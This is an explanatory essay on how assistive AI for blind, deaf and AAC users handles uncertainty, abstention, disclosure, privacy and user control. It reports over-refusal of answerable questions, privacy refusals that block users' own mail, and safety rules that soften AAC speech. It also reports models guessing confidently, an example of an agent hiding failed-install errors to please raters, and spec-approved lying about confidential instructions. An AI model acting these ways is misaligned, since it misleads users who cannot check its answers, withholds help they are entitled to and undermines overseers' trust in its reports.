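An app could warn users only about details that affect what they do next. Users don't need to hear it if models disagree about whether a bottle of ibuprofen is on an oak or a pine counter. A warning like "It looks like 200 mg, but it could be 100 mg" is worth the extra seconds, and it gives the user a specific question for a pharmacist. The app won't always pick out the details that matter, so users should also be able to ask for the full list of disagreements. Chen and colleagues suggest letting users set how much disagreement triggers a warning.

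Sound could shorten some warnings. For live video, Chen and colleagues suggest using a softer or higher voice for doubtful claims. Most of their participants were open to formats other than text but thought text worked well enough. One strongly preferred text because she had struggled to interpret a sound that Seeing AI uses to indicate darkness.

A captioning system could show its warnings about uncertain words to the speaker instead of the reader. Berke and colleagues proposed giving speakers feedback so that they could change how they spoke. A doctor who saw a drug name marked as uncertain would know the right word and could write it down for the patient. The marks would not distract the patient, but the system would still miss errors that had high confidence scores.

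Listing alternatives stops being useful when there are too many. If a label is so blurred that the most likely dose has only a 30 percent chance of being right, the app should ask for another photo instead of reading out five possible doses.

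## Why systems guess when they should decline, and how to change that

Many models state a dose even when the label is too blurred to read, partly because developers test and train them in ways that reward guessing.

### How scoring rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts *L* points for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

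p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than L / (1 + L). A model therefore scores best by answering above that threshold and declining below it. The table applies this rule to a blurred label on which "200 mg" has a 55 percent chance of being right.

| Cost of a wrong answer (*L*) | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Expected score for "200 mg" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.55 |
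| 1 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.50 |
| 99 | 99% | −44.00 |

Most tests set *L* at 0, so guessing never loses points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is a major reason finished models still hallucinate. They compare the models to students who guess on an exam because a blank earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit but might still score "I don't know" below an answer containing a hallucination.

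"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces these errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts appear too rarely for it to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the paper's analysis predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but that would lower its score on most benchmarks.

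When a label is blurred, the information is missing from the photo rather than from the training text, but the same scoring argument applies.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each test question. A question could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90 percent confident, because a wrong answer loses 9 points. (For a threshold of 75 percent they give a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) An assistive app could similarly use a low threshold for questions about soup and a high one for questions about medicine.

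A threshold works only if the model's confidence is accurate. When *L* is 9, an answer that is right 70 percent of the time loses 2 points on average.

### Tests with unanswerable photos

An app often has good reason to decline questions about blind people's photos. Crowdworkers considered about 28 percent of the questions in VizWiz difficult to answer, according to *BLaVe-CoT* (2025).

Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, tested six models on 600 VizWiz questions, 230 of which crowdworkers had marked unanswerable. GPT-4V declined 82 percent of the unanswerable questions, while Gemini declined only 14 percent. When explicitly instructed to decline such questions, GPT-4V declined 88 percent and Gemini 51 percent. The researchers counted any answer that admitted failure as declining, even if it also offered a guess.

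More recent open models have the same problem. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested nine small ones on 512 VizWiz questions, 166 of them unanswerable. By default, the five models they report in detail declined only 11 to 25 percent of the unanswerable questions.

They also found that a popular method for reducing hallucinations can make models less likely to decline. Visual contrastive decoding takes the model's predictions for a photo and subtracts its predictions for a degraded copy, which favours words that depend on the original. But a degraded photo also makes the model more likely to say that it can't tell, so the subtraction can remove its tendency to decline. In a separate test of recognising dishes, nine models using the standard method declined only 3 times in 21,816 answers.

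Zhang and colleagues changed the method so that an instruction to decline keeps its full effect. They score each possible next word as:

g + α × (c − r)

Here *g* is the word's log probability given the original photo and the instruction to decline when unsure. Without that instruction, the word's log probability is *c* for the original photo and *r* for the degraded copy. The number α sets how strongly the comparison counts.

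The table compares each model's default results, which use neither contrastive method, with its results under the new one. The last column is effective reliability, a measure that Whitehead and colleagues introduced in 2022. It gives credit for correct answers, deducts points for wrong ones (here, 1 point each) and gives 0 for declining. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answer score | Effective reliability |
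|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.5 → 78.9 | 26.3 → 14.0 | −31.4 → −18.4 |
| LLaVA-Mistral | 25.3 → 79.5 | 19.4 → 14.5 | −45.7 → −20.1 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 10.8 → 68.7 | 29.2 → 26.5 | −28.6 → −4.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.8 → 50.6 | 24.4 → 16.4 | −38.1 → −38.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 16.3 → 70.5 | 37.5 → 27.2 | −6.6 → −4.2 |

Standard contrastive decoding did worse than the default: these five models declined only 4 to 15 percent of the unanswerable questions. The new method improved effective reliability over standard contrastive decoding in all nine models. But every effective reliability score in the table is negative, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher. A second version of the method raised two models slightly above zero. The scoring compares answers with crowdworkers' wording, so it probably marks some correct answers as wrong.

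With the improvement, Qwen3-VL declined 117 of the 166 unanswerable questions instead of 27, but it also declined 58 of the 346 answerable ones instead of 1.

In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) also tested larger commercial models. They used ordinary photos rather than blind people's photos, and removed questions whose wording gave away whether they were answerable. Each model first answered the questions normally. In a separate test, it only had to judge whether each question was answerable.

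| | Eight open models | Three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined when answering normally | 11.4% | 16.3% |
| Unanswerable questions identified when asked to judge | 78.0% | 94.9% |
| Answerable questions answered when answering normally | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Answerable questions identified when asked to judge | 77.2% | 68.4% |

The models could often identify a question as unanswerable but answered it anyway. He and Chen could also separate answerable from unanswerable questions using one small model's internal activity as it answered normally. *VisionTrap* (2025) similarly describes models that often gave a confident wrong answer even after their reasoning had correctly identified a question as unanswerable.

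He and Chen then trained two small models to decide whether to answer before writing anything else. On their own test, the smaller model's rate of correct decisions rose from 57 to 86 percent. On two other benchmarks, it rose only from 53 to 57 percent and from 51 to 55 percent. So developers can't assume that a model trained to decline on one kind of photo will do so on another.

### Training on approval from people who cannot check

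Developers also train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate answers and the model learns to produce answers that people would rate highly. An answer can earn a high rating by sounding competent or flattering the user, even if it isn't true.

Suppose raters judge an app's readings of labels without seeing the labels themselves. They approve a confident reading 90 percent of the time, whether or not it is correct, and approve "the label is too blurred" 40 percent of the time. If the training reward is the approval rate, a confident guess averages 0.9 and declining averages 0.4. Training would favour the guess even if it were right only one time in twenty.

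Now suppose the raters can check the labels, and they approve true readings 90 percent of the time and false ones 5 percent. A reading with a 55 percent chance of being right would earn:

0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.05 ≈ 0.52

This is still more than the 0.4 it would get for declining. The model would score best by guessing whenever its chance of being right was above 41 percent. Raising that threshold to 90 percent would require raters to approve of declining about 82 percent of the time. Developers would therefore need to let raters check answers and also tell them how bad a wrong answer is.

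Sighted raters who have only the same blurred photo also have trouble checking the answer. They can see that the photo doesn't support the reading, but they need the bottle or a clear photo of it to know whether the dose is right.

### What the theory proves

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a general result about training on ratings from people who see only part of what happened. The argument has four steps:

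1. Every outcome has a true value. For the blurred label, a right reading might be worth 1, a wrong one −9 and declining 0.
2. Raters cannot see the whole outcome, so they rate it by what they believe happened.
3. With enough ratings, training finds the behaviour that looks best to the raters, whether or not it is best.
4. How good a behaviour looks equals its true value, plus the average amount by which raters overestimate it, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it.

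If the behaviour that looks best to raters is worse than the behaviour that really is best, they must be overestimating it more, underestimating it less, or both. Neither case requires any intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means giving up some real value to make a better impression.

In the label example, guessing "200 mg" has a true value of −3.5. If raters believe that a confident reading is right 95 percent of the time, they will value the guess at 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 and prefer it to declining, which is worth 0. Averaged over all guesses, overestimating the wrong ones adds about 4.3 points to the raters' valuation, and underestimating the right ones subtracts about 0.3.

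The paper's example of deceptive inflation is an AI agent that installs software and hides the error messages when an installation fails. A rater may prefer the clean log to an honest one that shows the error. In the example of overjustification, the agent produces a long log to prove that the installation worked, though the rater would rather not read it.

The gap between appearance and reality would disappear if raters knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly about it. Real raters can't do this, but telling them how often confident readings are wrong might help. Lang and colleagues also tried building the raters' beliefs into the training. This produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulations, but in general the ratings may not contain enough information to show what people want.

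Later work has suggested other remedies. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) addresses cases where raters see only part of what happened. It proposes limiting the model that learns from their ratings to what they saw, since it might otherwise wrongly learn that people approve of things they never noticed. *RLHS* (2025) considers what happens after users act on an answer. An assistive app could similarly ask for a rating after a pharmacist has checked the bottle. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) adds a monitor that reads the full record of what an AI agent did, but Li, Liu and colleagues tested it on small text-based agents rather than assistive tools.

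### Do blind readers prefer confident guesses?

Huh and colleagues asked 20 blind and low-vision people and 20 sighted people to rate answers to VizWiz questions from GPT-4V, Gemini and human experts. The blind and low-vision raters rated all three sources equally plausible, averaging 0.84 out of 1. Sighted raters who could see the photos rated Gemini's answers significantly less correct than the others. The two groups answered slightly different questions, but the researchers also report that blind and low-vision raters tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted raters did.

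In interviews, blind and low-vision raters said that detail made an answer more believable and that expressions of uncertainty affected their trust. Answers from GPT-4V and the experts were more detailed than Gemini's but included expressions of uncertainty more often, which helped Gemini's short answers seem just as trustworthy, even though Gemini rarely declined unanswerable questions.

These plausibility ratings would therefore give a developer little reason to train a model to decline. But when the raters ranked the answers overall, every group preferred those from GPT-4V and the experts to Gemini's, often because they contained more information. Raters do not always prefer the confident guess, especially if the more cautious answer is also more useful.

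The theory has not yet been tested on assistive products. Lang and colleagues assume that what raters see depends on what happened, not directly on what the AI tells them. In assistive use, the user may have only the AI's report. This could make the problem worse, but the theorem does not cover this case.

It is also unclear how much assistive models learn from people who can't check the source. Lang and colleagues note that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed training on ChatGPT users' feedback, which could include ratings from blind users. But other raters may see the photos. To test whether raters' lack of access causes guessing, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on ratings from people who have clear photos of the labels and one on ratings from people who don't. If the second copy guessed more often on blurred labels, that would be strong evidence that the lack of access was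 the cause.

### Asking for a better photo

Declining is more useful if the app also tells the user what to do next. In tests by Huh and colleagues, GPT-4V included a suggestion in 63 percent of its answers to unanswerable questions, experts in 27 percent, and Gemini in 7 percent. Blind and low-vision raters found GPT-4V's frequent remarks about photo quality repetitive and unnecessary, except when the remarks explained why it couldn't answer. So an app should leave out remarks about photo quality when it can read the label.

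The advice also has to fit the problem. The *VB* benchmark (2026) tests whether models can tell if a photo supports an answer and, if it doesn't, identify why. It also includes slightly edited photos to check that a model changes its judgement only when the evidence changes. An assistive app could turn each reason into an instruction, as in these hypothetical examples.

| Problem | What the app could say |
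|---|---|
| Part of the label is outside the photo | "I can't see the right side of the label. Move the phone to the right." |
| Something covers the text | "Your thumb is over the dose. Hold the bottle by its cap." |
| The photo is blurred | "The text is blurred. Rest your elbow on the table and hold the phone still." |
| No photo could answer the question | "The label doesn't show whether this is safe with your other medicines. Ask a pharmacist." |

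The last case matters because a user could otherwise keep taking photos that can't help. If two or three photos fail for the same reason, the app should suggest something else.

### Asking the speaker about a few words

Captioning software can ask the speaker to repeat the part it could not hear. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) describes a system that does this during a conversation. It asks what the speaker said between two words it did hear, such as "take" and "daily". A language model then uses the reply to correct only that part of the transcript.

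As well as looking for words that are likely to be wrong, the system estimates whether hearing them again more clearly would help. A clearer repetition might not help if two words sound the same. The researchers trained the system on conversations recorded by both distant and close microphones. Where the recogniser got different words from the two recordings, the system learned that a clearer repetition might fix the error.

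It also estimates how many words are missing between transcribed words, which ordinary confidence scores can't measure. If captions dropped "not" from a doctor's warning, the system could in principle ask about the gap.

The system decides when to interrupt by weighing the errors it expects to fix against the disruption and the number of words the speaker must repeat. On recordings of meetings, it removed 23 percent of word errors when a synthetic voice supplied the repetitions and 16 percent when they came from the close microphones.

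Those results required about five interruptions a minute, which few people would tolerate. A language model that edited the transcript without interrupting anyone removed 6 percent of the errors, and the new system needed up to two interruptions a minute to beat it.

A medical captioning system could instead ask only about doses, drug names and words such as "not". Parashar and colleagues count every word error equally, so their results don't show how well this would work. They also simulated the replies, and real speakers might rephrase what they said instead of repeating it. They did not test the system with deaf users.

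The researchers warn that speakers may face more interruptions if the recogniser handles their accents badly. They also recommend marking the corrected parts, because the language model can insert words that nobody said.

### Passing the question to a person

If another photo or a repetition does not help, the app could offer to connect the user to a volunteer or a paid agent. Nobody seems to have published a test of how an assistive AI should do this, but the expert answers collected by Huh and colleagues give some idea of what people can add. The experts spent about four minutes on each question and answered 99 of the 230 that crowdworkers had marked unanswerable. Not all of their answers were right, but some of the "unanswerable" photos clearly contained useful information.

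The experts could not answer the other 131, so sending the same bad photo to a person will often fail. A live video call would be better, because the helper could tell the user how to turn the bottle.

The app should pass the question to the helper and explain what it could not read, so the user does not have to start again. It could also withhold its own guess until the helper has looked, since hearing "200 mg" first might influence what the helper sees. Before sharing anything, it should ask the user's permission and say who will see the material. A user might accept a volunteer's help with a can of soup but want a trained agent or a relative to read a medical letter.

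For captions, the best helper may be the speaker, who could type in a doubtful word without asking the reader to manage the repair.

### The cost of declining too often

The first threshold assumed that declining is worth 0. In practice it is worth more if it quickly leads to a reliable answer and less if it leaves the user stuck. If declining is worth *V*, the app should answer when its chance of being right is above:

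(L + V) / (1 + L)

The table uses hypothetical values of *V*, with a wrong answer still costing 9.

| What happens after the app declines | *V* | Answer above |
|---|---|---|
| A helper reads the label within a minute | 0.5 | 95% |
| The user neither gains nor loses | 0 | 90% |
| The user spends half an hour finding help | −1 | 80% |
| The user misses the last bus home | −4 | 50% |

An app can reasonably decline to answer more often if it offers better help afterwards. An app that offers no help should not use the same threshold for declining as one that can connect the user to a person in seconds.

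He and Chen's results give a rough idea of what users lose when an app is too cautious. Suppose a blind user asks 100 questions, 28 of them unanswerable, and the app behaves like the average closed model in their test.

| | Answers normally | Declines whenever it judges a question unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions it answers anyway | 23 | 1 |
| Answerable questions it declines | 1 | 23 |

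The second app avoids 22 guesses but refuses 22 more questions that it could have answered. This would be a good trade for medicine labels and a bad one for choosing a shirt. A user who gets too many refusals might also switch to an app that always answers.

GPT-4V was also too cautious in some cases. In tests by Huh and colleagues, about a third of the questions it declined were answerable, and explicitly instructing it to decline made this slightly worse without improving the accuracy of its answers.

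When the app cannot answer confidently, it can often give a tentative or partial answer instead of declining. GPT-4V and the experts sometimes gave a tentative guess and explained the problem, for example by saying that the colour suggested pasta sauce but the text was not legible enough to identify the product. This may be enough for someone looking for pasta sauce. If a medicine label shows the drug's name clearly but not the dose, the app could name the drug and decline to give the dose.

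For AAC users, declining usually means offering no suggestion. A wrong suggestion does less harm if the user can read and reject it, so a system can then reasonably offer suggestions that have only a 30 percent chance of being right. The minimum chance should be higher for users who find suggestions hard to read, and much higher if the device speaks without waiting for approval.

Developers need tests that penalise both guessing and declining questions the model could answer. *Dr. No* (2026) uses a measure called dual accuracy, which gives credit only if a model answers a solvable question correctly and declines its unsolvable counterpart. A model that always answers scores zero, and so does one that always declines. A similar test of AI for blind users could pair a clear photo of a medicine bottle with a blurred photo of the same bottle.

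## What the system should disclose, and whose wishes it should follow

An assistive app can accurately report how uncertain its output is and still mislead its user by leaving things out or following someone else's instructions. A clinic may want captions without swear words, a school may want a pupil's device to use only polite language, and a stranger on a train may not want an app to describe her face. The companies that train the underlying models publish rules for some of these conflicts and leave others to app developers.

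### The developers' published rules

*Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it last revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Both companies admit their models can fall short of these documents.

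The October 2025 edition of the Spec banned even the white lies that people tell to make each other feel better (OpenAI, 2025). The constitution sets much the same standard for Claude.

Under the 2025 Spec, models were also supposed to express doubt whenever it should affect what the user does. The Spec ranked outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order suits blind users too, but a confident wrong answer is much worse for people who can't check it.

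When instructions conflict, OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the company that builds an app on the model, then the user's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new editions and found this order fundamentally unchanged. Anthropic likewise names three principals for Claude: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build on its models, and the users. Claude's constitution lets operators restrict what Claude does, but not turn it against the users it serves.

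If an AAC company tells an OpenAI model to keep every suggestion polite and a user asks for a rude one, the model follows the company's instruction. OpenAI gave app makers this freedom partly because it expected those with overly restrictive rules to lose customers. But customers will leave only if they can notice a restriction and switch to another product. An AAC user whose school or insurer chose the device may be unable to do either.

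These rules are for users in general. Two examples in the 2025 Spec come close to a blind user's situation but assume the user can see. In one, someone sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI rejected a guess of ibuprofen and approved a reply that asked the user to name the medicine. In the other, glare hides part of a printed page, and the approved reply asks the user to adjust the page or read it out loud. Both replies are honest, but a blind user can't read the label or the page. To adjust the page, they would need to know which way to turn it.

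Honesty rules also place few limits on text that a model drafts on someone's behalf. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, explains that Anthropic treats "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate, differently from sincere ones. If an AAC app suggests "I loved your party", the model has not lied, because the sentence isn't its own claim. But the user's friend will take it as the user's sincere opinion.

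Faithfulness to the user is a better test for such drafts. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the 2026 Spec about a user who might later regret an angry email. The model may raise this with the user, but it must not act as if the user had already made the choice it predicts. An AAC app predicts what the user would choose to say each time it makes a suggestion, so it should wait for the user's approval before it speaks.

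### Observation, inference and opinion

Honesty about images also means telling the user what kind of statement each detail is. Suppose a blind person photographs a loaf of bread and asks whether it is still good.

| Kind of statement | Example | When to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | "There are grey-green patches on two slices." | When it bears on the question |
| Inference | "They are probably mould." | With the evidence for it |
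| Opinion | "It looks disgusting." | If the user asks for one |
| Omission | "There is a date on the bag that I haven't read out." | When it could change what the user does |

Evidence gives the user something to check. A user who hears only "The bread is mouldy" has to accept or reject the whole answer, but if the system mentions grey-green patches, they can smell the bread or remember that they bought a seeded loaf. When Be My AI described a guide dog to Adnin and Das's participants, it could have removed the need to demand proof by saying that the dog might be a guide dog because the man had a white cane.

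Observation and inference overlap, since a model has to infer even that it is looking at bread. A practical test is to count a statement as an observation if sighted people would agree with it from the photo alone. They would agree that there are patches, but some might take them for flour. The test doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can invent a detail and report it as an observation.

An app can't list everything it left out, but it can often say what kind of thing it skipped. "There is also a warning panel" takes about two seconds to hear and tells the user what to ask for next. The app can do this only for content the model detected, so the user still won't hear about a warning the model missed.

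### Clothes and looks

A blind person who asks an app "Does this look good on me?" may have only its answer to rely on, whereas a sighted person could also look in a mirror. A flattering answer could lead the blind person to wear a stained shirt to a job interview.

Under the 2025 Spec, models were not supposed to change their factual answers to agree with the user. When a user asked for criticism, the model was supposed to act as "a firm sounding board". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, under the current edition, the model should also avoid telling people what it thinks they want to hear.

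If a blind user asks whether a tie goes with a shirt, a useful answer might be: "The tie is navy and the shirt is black. Some people avoid that combination because the colours are so close. There is also a pale mark on your left cuff." The user learns the colours and a common convention, and can decide whether to follow it. "You look great" would give them none of that information. The app should mention the mark without being asked, because the user would want to know and may have no other way to find out.

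This doesn't require the app to comment on the user's weight or skin when the user asked about a tie. If the user asks what their face looks like, the app should describe it as plainly as anything else. A question like "Am I attractive?" has no factual answer, and a score out of ten would make one model's taste sound like a measurement. The 2025 Spec told models to present opinions as subjective instead of as uncertain facts, which is the right approach here.

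### Faces and bystanders

In July 2023, The New York Times reported that Be My AI, then still in testing, had stopped describing people's faces to Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester. The app told him it had obscured them for privacy reasons. Mosen was disappointed and felt he should have the same information as a sighted person. OpenAI was worried about laws in places such as Illinois and Europe that require consent to use people's biometric data. It also worried that the model would make judgements it shouldn't, for example about someone's gender or emotional state.

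The app later became more open about people, and was describing their age and gender by the time Xie and colleagues studied it.

Mosen's argument is strong for descriptions but weaker for names. Sighted people in a room can see that a man has red hair and is smiling, so telling a blind person the same thing reveals nothing about him that the others can't already see. But sighted people, who recognise friends and famous people, can't identify a stranger by sight, so an app that named strangers would give blind users a power that sighted people don't have.

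Recognising friends is closer to what sighted people do. Microsoft's Seeing AI has let users teach it the faces of people they know. In 2022, Microsoft withdrew general access to software that guessed traits such as age, gender and emotion from faces, but kept those features available for Seeing AI because of their value to blind people.

Recognising a few friends is also far less error-prone than searching for a stranger. Suppose a face matcher wrongly reports a match once in every 10,000 comparisons. Comparing a stranger's photo with the faces of 50 friends carries about a 0.5 percent chance of a false match, while searching a database of a million faces produces about 100 false matches on average. Some friends are siblings who look alike, so 0.5 percent is probably too low, but the difference is still very large. A blind user is unlikely to notice a wrong name unless the person speaks.

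Bystanders are not principals, so they have no authority over the model. Under the 2025 Spec, text within an image also had no authority by default, so a "No photography" sign was information to pass on to the user, not an instruction the model had to obey. The rules protect bystanders mainly by limiting harm. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 Spec puts more emphasis on private personal information in the rules that neither app makers nor users can override.

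An app can reduce the harm to bystanders without hiding them from the user. For example, it could process the photo on the phone, delete it afterwards, and say that someone is standing in the doorway without describing them in detail. None of this requires the user to know less than a sighted person would.

Privacy rules can also keep users from reading their own information. The app that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues tested refused to read some text it classed as sensitive. The app often can't tell whether a bank letter belongs to the user, but a sighted person holding the letter could read it either way, so refusing mostly hurts blind users.

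### Race, gender and disability

Sighted people also guess race, gender and disability from appearance, and they are sometimes wrong. But unlike a blind user who hears "an Asian woman", they can see what the guess was based on.

An app can describe the visible evidence, such as hair, skin tone and clothing. If a profile or name badge gives the person's own description, the app should use that. It should describe skin tone for everyone in a photo or for no one, because mentioning it only for darker-skinned people would treat white skin as normal.

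One example in the 2025 Spec supports this caution. A user asks what to ask "my nurse", and OpenAI marks it as a violation if the reply calls the nurse "her". A photo gives more evidence of gender than the word "nurse" does, but the app can still write "the nurse" when gender doesn't matter.

When describing someone who may be disabled, it is usually safer for a system to name a visible object than to infer a diagnosis. It can describe "a person with a white cane", but calling them "a blind person" is an inference, since many people who use canes have some sight. Models may also get the object wrong. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models failed to recognise white canes, and other research in which they repeated stereotypes about disabled people.

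Descriptions of appearance can become long and evasive, though. If a user asks directly whether the people on a conference panel are all white men, the app should say whether they appear to be and add that it cannot tell how they identify. A list of their hairstyles would not answer the question.

### Swearing, tidying and condensing in captions

Speech recognisers often change captions by design as well as by mistake. As of 2025, Microsoft's speech service replaced swear words with asterisks by default, but app makers could choose to keep or remove the words. Google's service left them in unless the app maker turned on a filter.

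Asterisks at least show the reader that someone swore. If the software removes the word, "I don't give a damn about the deadline" could become "I don't give a about the deadline", which looks like a recognition error. "That was damn good" would become "That was good", which looks correct, so the reader would miss how strongly the speaker felt.

The BBC's subtitle guidelines tell subtitlers to keep strong language wherever possible, because deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers find its removal irritating and condescending. The same rule seems right for captioning conversation. A hearing person in a meeting hears the swearing, and may need to know that a colleague is furious. A workplace that objects to swearing should raise it with the person who swore rather than censor the captions.

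Removing "um" and repeated words is less controversial because it makes captions easier to read, but it can change the meaning. Suppose a doctor says, "It's, um, I think it's probably benign," and the caption reads, "It's benign." Without the "um," "I think," and "probably," the patient can't know that the doctor was less sure than the caption suggests.

Tidying captions can also affect how readers see the speaker. Tang and colleagues criticise systems that correct dysfluent speech, such as stuttering, for making disabled people fit the standards of non-disabled people. A person who stutters may not want software to remove the stutter from their captions, though some speakers may prefer it, and writing out every repeated sound would slow the reader down. The speaker should have a say in how captions present a stutter, but the software should keep every word that affects the meaning.

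The case for condensed captions is stronger, because some people can't read as fast as others talk. If someone speaks at 180 words a minute and a reader can manage 140, the reader falls 40 words further behind every minute or has to skip that many. Cutting about 22 percent of the words would let the reader keep up, if the software cut the right ones.

US federal rules require television captions to match the spoken words without paraphrasing, except where there isn't enough time, but they don't settle what a meeting app should do. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people also differ in what they want. One caption user surveyed by Thompson and colleagues preferred incomplete captions that kept pace with the speech. Someone following a casual story may be glad of a shorter version, while a patient learning about the risks of surgery may want every word.

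The reader should therefore choose between verbatim and condensed captions, with verbatim as the default. A condensed caption could carry a small mark that opens the full text, and the app could save a verbatim transcript for later. The mark would appear on the whole display rather than on individual words, so it should be less distracting than the confidence marks that readers disliked.

### Who controls an AAC user's words

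Parents can tell off a speaking teenager for swearing, but they can remove swear words from an AAC device before a teenager can use them. Schools, insurers and manufacturers may have similar power over what a user can say, when they can say it and on what kind of device.

The National Joint Committee for the Communication Needs of Persons with Severe Disabilities, a coalition of US organisations, publishes a list of communication rights, including the rights to share opinions, to refuse things, and to have access to working AAC at all times. Local practice doesn't always follow these principles.

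In the United States, a school that buys a speech device for a child doesn't have to let the child use it at home unless the team planning the child's education decides that the child needs it there, so a child could be without the device they speak with at weekends. Funders can also restrict what devices do. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people and some disabled people, long covered only devices dedicated to speech. In 2015 it began to allow devices that could also send texts and emails.

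Blocked vocabulary can do serious harm. If a child can't spell and the device has no words for genitals, the child can't use it to report sexual abuse. The adults who removed those words may have thought they were rude, or may not have considered why a child would need them.

Hiding words is sometimes justified. A therapist may start with 20 buttons because 200 would overwhelm a new user, then reveal more as the user learns. This helps the user speak, as long as someone does reveal the rest and the user can ask for more. Parents can also have good reasons to control purchases, web access or what data a young child's device collects, and they can do this without limiting what the child can say.

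Language models allow a weaker kind of blocking, in which a company lets users type anything but has its app suggest only polite messages. The eye-gaze typist in the party example can accept a suggestion in eight seconds, but typing and speaking "Bloody hell" would take 48, six times as long, and by then the conversation would have moved on.

A general-purpose model may also refuse or soften a message because of its safety rules. A rule against producing sexual or violent text may make sense when a stranger asks for a story, but it could also stop an AAC user from describing an assault to the police. Even a warning burdens the user more than usual, because each extra question takes several selections to answer. The app could save warnings for actions that are hard to undo, such as emailing the wrong person.

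By default, an adult user should have the vocabulary of a speaking adult. A child should be able to say what a speaking child of the same age could say, including things their parents would rather not hear. Other people may decide what is appropriate in their home or classroom, and they can respond to the user as they would to anyone else.

### Testing the equal-access argument

Mosen's complaint about faces also applies to captions and AAC. The argument is that assistive AI should give people what a sighted, hearing or speaking person would get in the same situation. This works well against restrictions that shield users from ordinary life, such as masking swear words or refusing to read users their own mail, but it has more problems in other cases.

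The risk of misidentification is a serious objection to giving blind users "the same information" about people that sighted people get. A sighted person who mistakes a stranger for a friend can look again, while a blind user hears a name with no sign of how the app reached it, and so faces more risk. But this is mostly a reason for the app to give evidence with each conclusion and admit doubt. It justifies withholding a name the app can't support, but not visible details such as red hair or a smile.

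Harm to third parties is a harder objection to answer. People in public accept that others will look at them, but an assistive app also uploads their picture to a company. An app can't easily check who is blind, so stalkers could also use a feature that named strangers for blind users. Equal access does not require that feature, because sighted people don't have it. Uploading pictures reduces bystanders' privacy even when the app only describes them, and the best response is to limit what companies keep.

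Some users want shorter text, so equal access should mean making the full content available without requiring users to go through all of it. A blind user who asks only for the price of a sandwich, or a deaf user who chooses condensed captions, is leaving out information much as sighted people do when they ignore most of what they see. But a sighted person can look back at what they ignored, so the full version must remain easily available to these users too.

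Tang and colleagues object more fundamentally that the argument treats able-bodied perception as the standard. They quote the DeafBlind writer John Lee Clark, who complains that access work assumes "there's only one world". They argue that AI for blind people mostly turns visual information into other forms and is based less on how blind people already make sense of things. For example, a sighted person's description of a café might start with the colour of the walls, but a blind visitor would rather know where the counter is and whether the floor changes from tile to carpet.

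This is a good reason not to design assistive AI by copying sighted people's descriptions, but it does not weaken the case against withholding information. A blind person may not care about the colour of the walls, but an app should not keep it from them. Equal access is therefore more useful as a minimum than as a design goal.

### Restrictions the user cannot discover

Some restrictions will remain, and users need to know when one has caused something to be left out. Ideally, they should also know who decided this and how to change it. If a restriction isn't disclosed, the output looks complete, so an assistive user often can't tell that anything is missing.

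| Restriction | Stated | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| No descriptions of faces | "Two people are at the table. This app doesn't describe faces." | "There is a table with two coffee cups." |
| No swearing in captions | "That was d*** good" | "That was good" |
| Condensed captions | A mark that opens the full text | A shorter sentence with no mark |
| Only polite suggestions | A setting that the user can see and change | A list of polite suggestions |

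Even a reasonable restriction is worse when the app doesn't disclose it. A user who is told that the app doesn't describe faces can ask a friend or try another app. If the app mentions only the coffee cups, the user may think they are alone.

OpenAI's 2025 rules told models to say so when they couldn't carry out an instruction, but also to protect instructions explicitly marked as confidential, by lying if necessary. In one example, OpenAI has secretly told the model not to use the word "delve". A user probes for the instruction and then asks whether the model has seen it recently, and the approved answer is "NO". OpenAI expected such cases to be extremely rare, and did not allow lies to protect instructions that were only assumed to be confidential. But if a confidential instruction banned descriptions of faces, a blind user who asked "Are you leaving anything out?" might get a false answer.

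The same edition encouraged app makers to be open about their important rules but did not require it, noting that users could always get a transparent experience from OpenAI's own products. A child with a locked AAC device cannot switch to ChatGPT the way a blind person with a phone can. OpenAI has since moved towards more disclosure about what its models can do. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update to the Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

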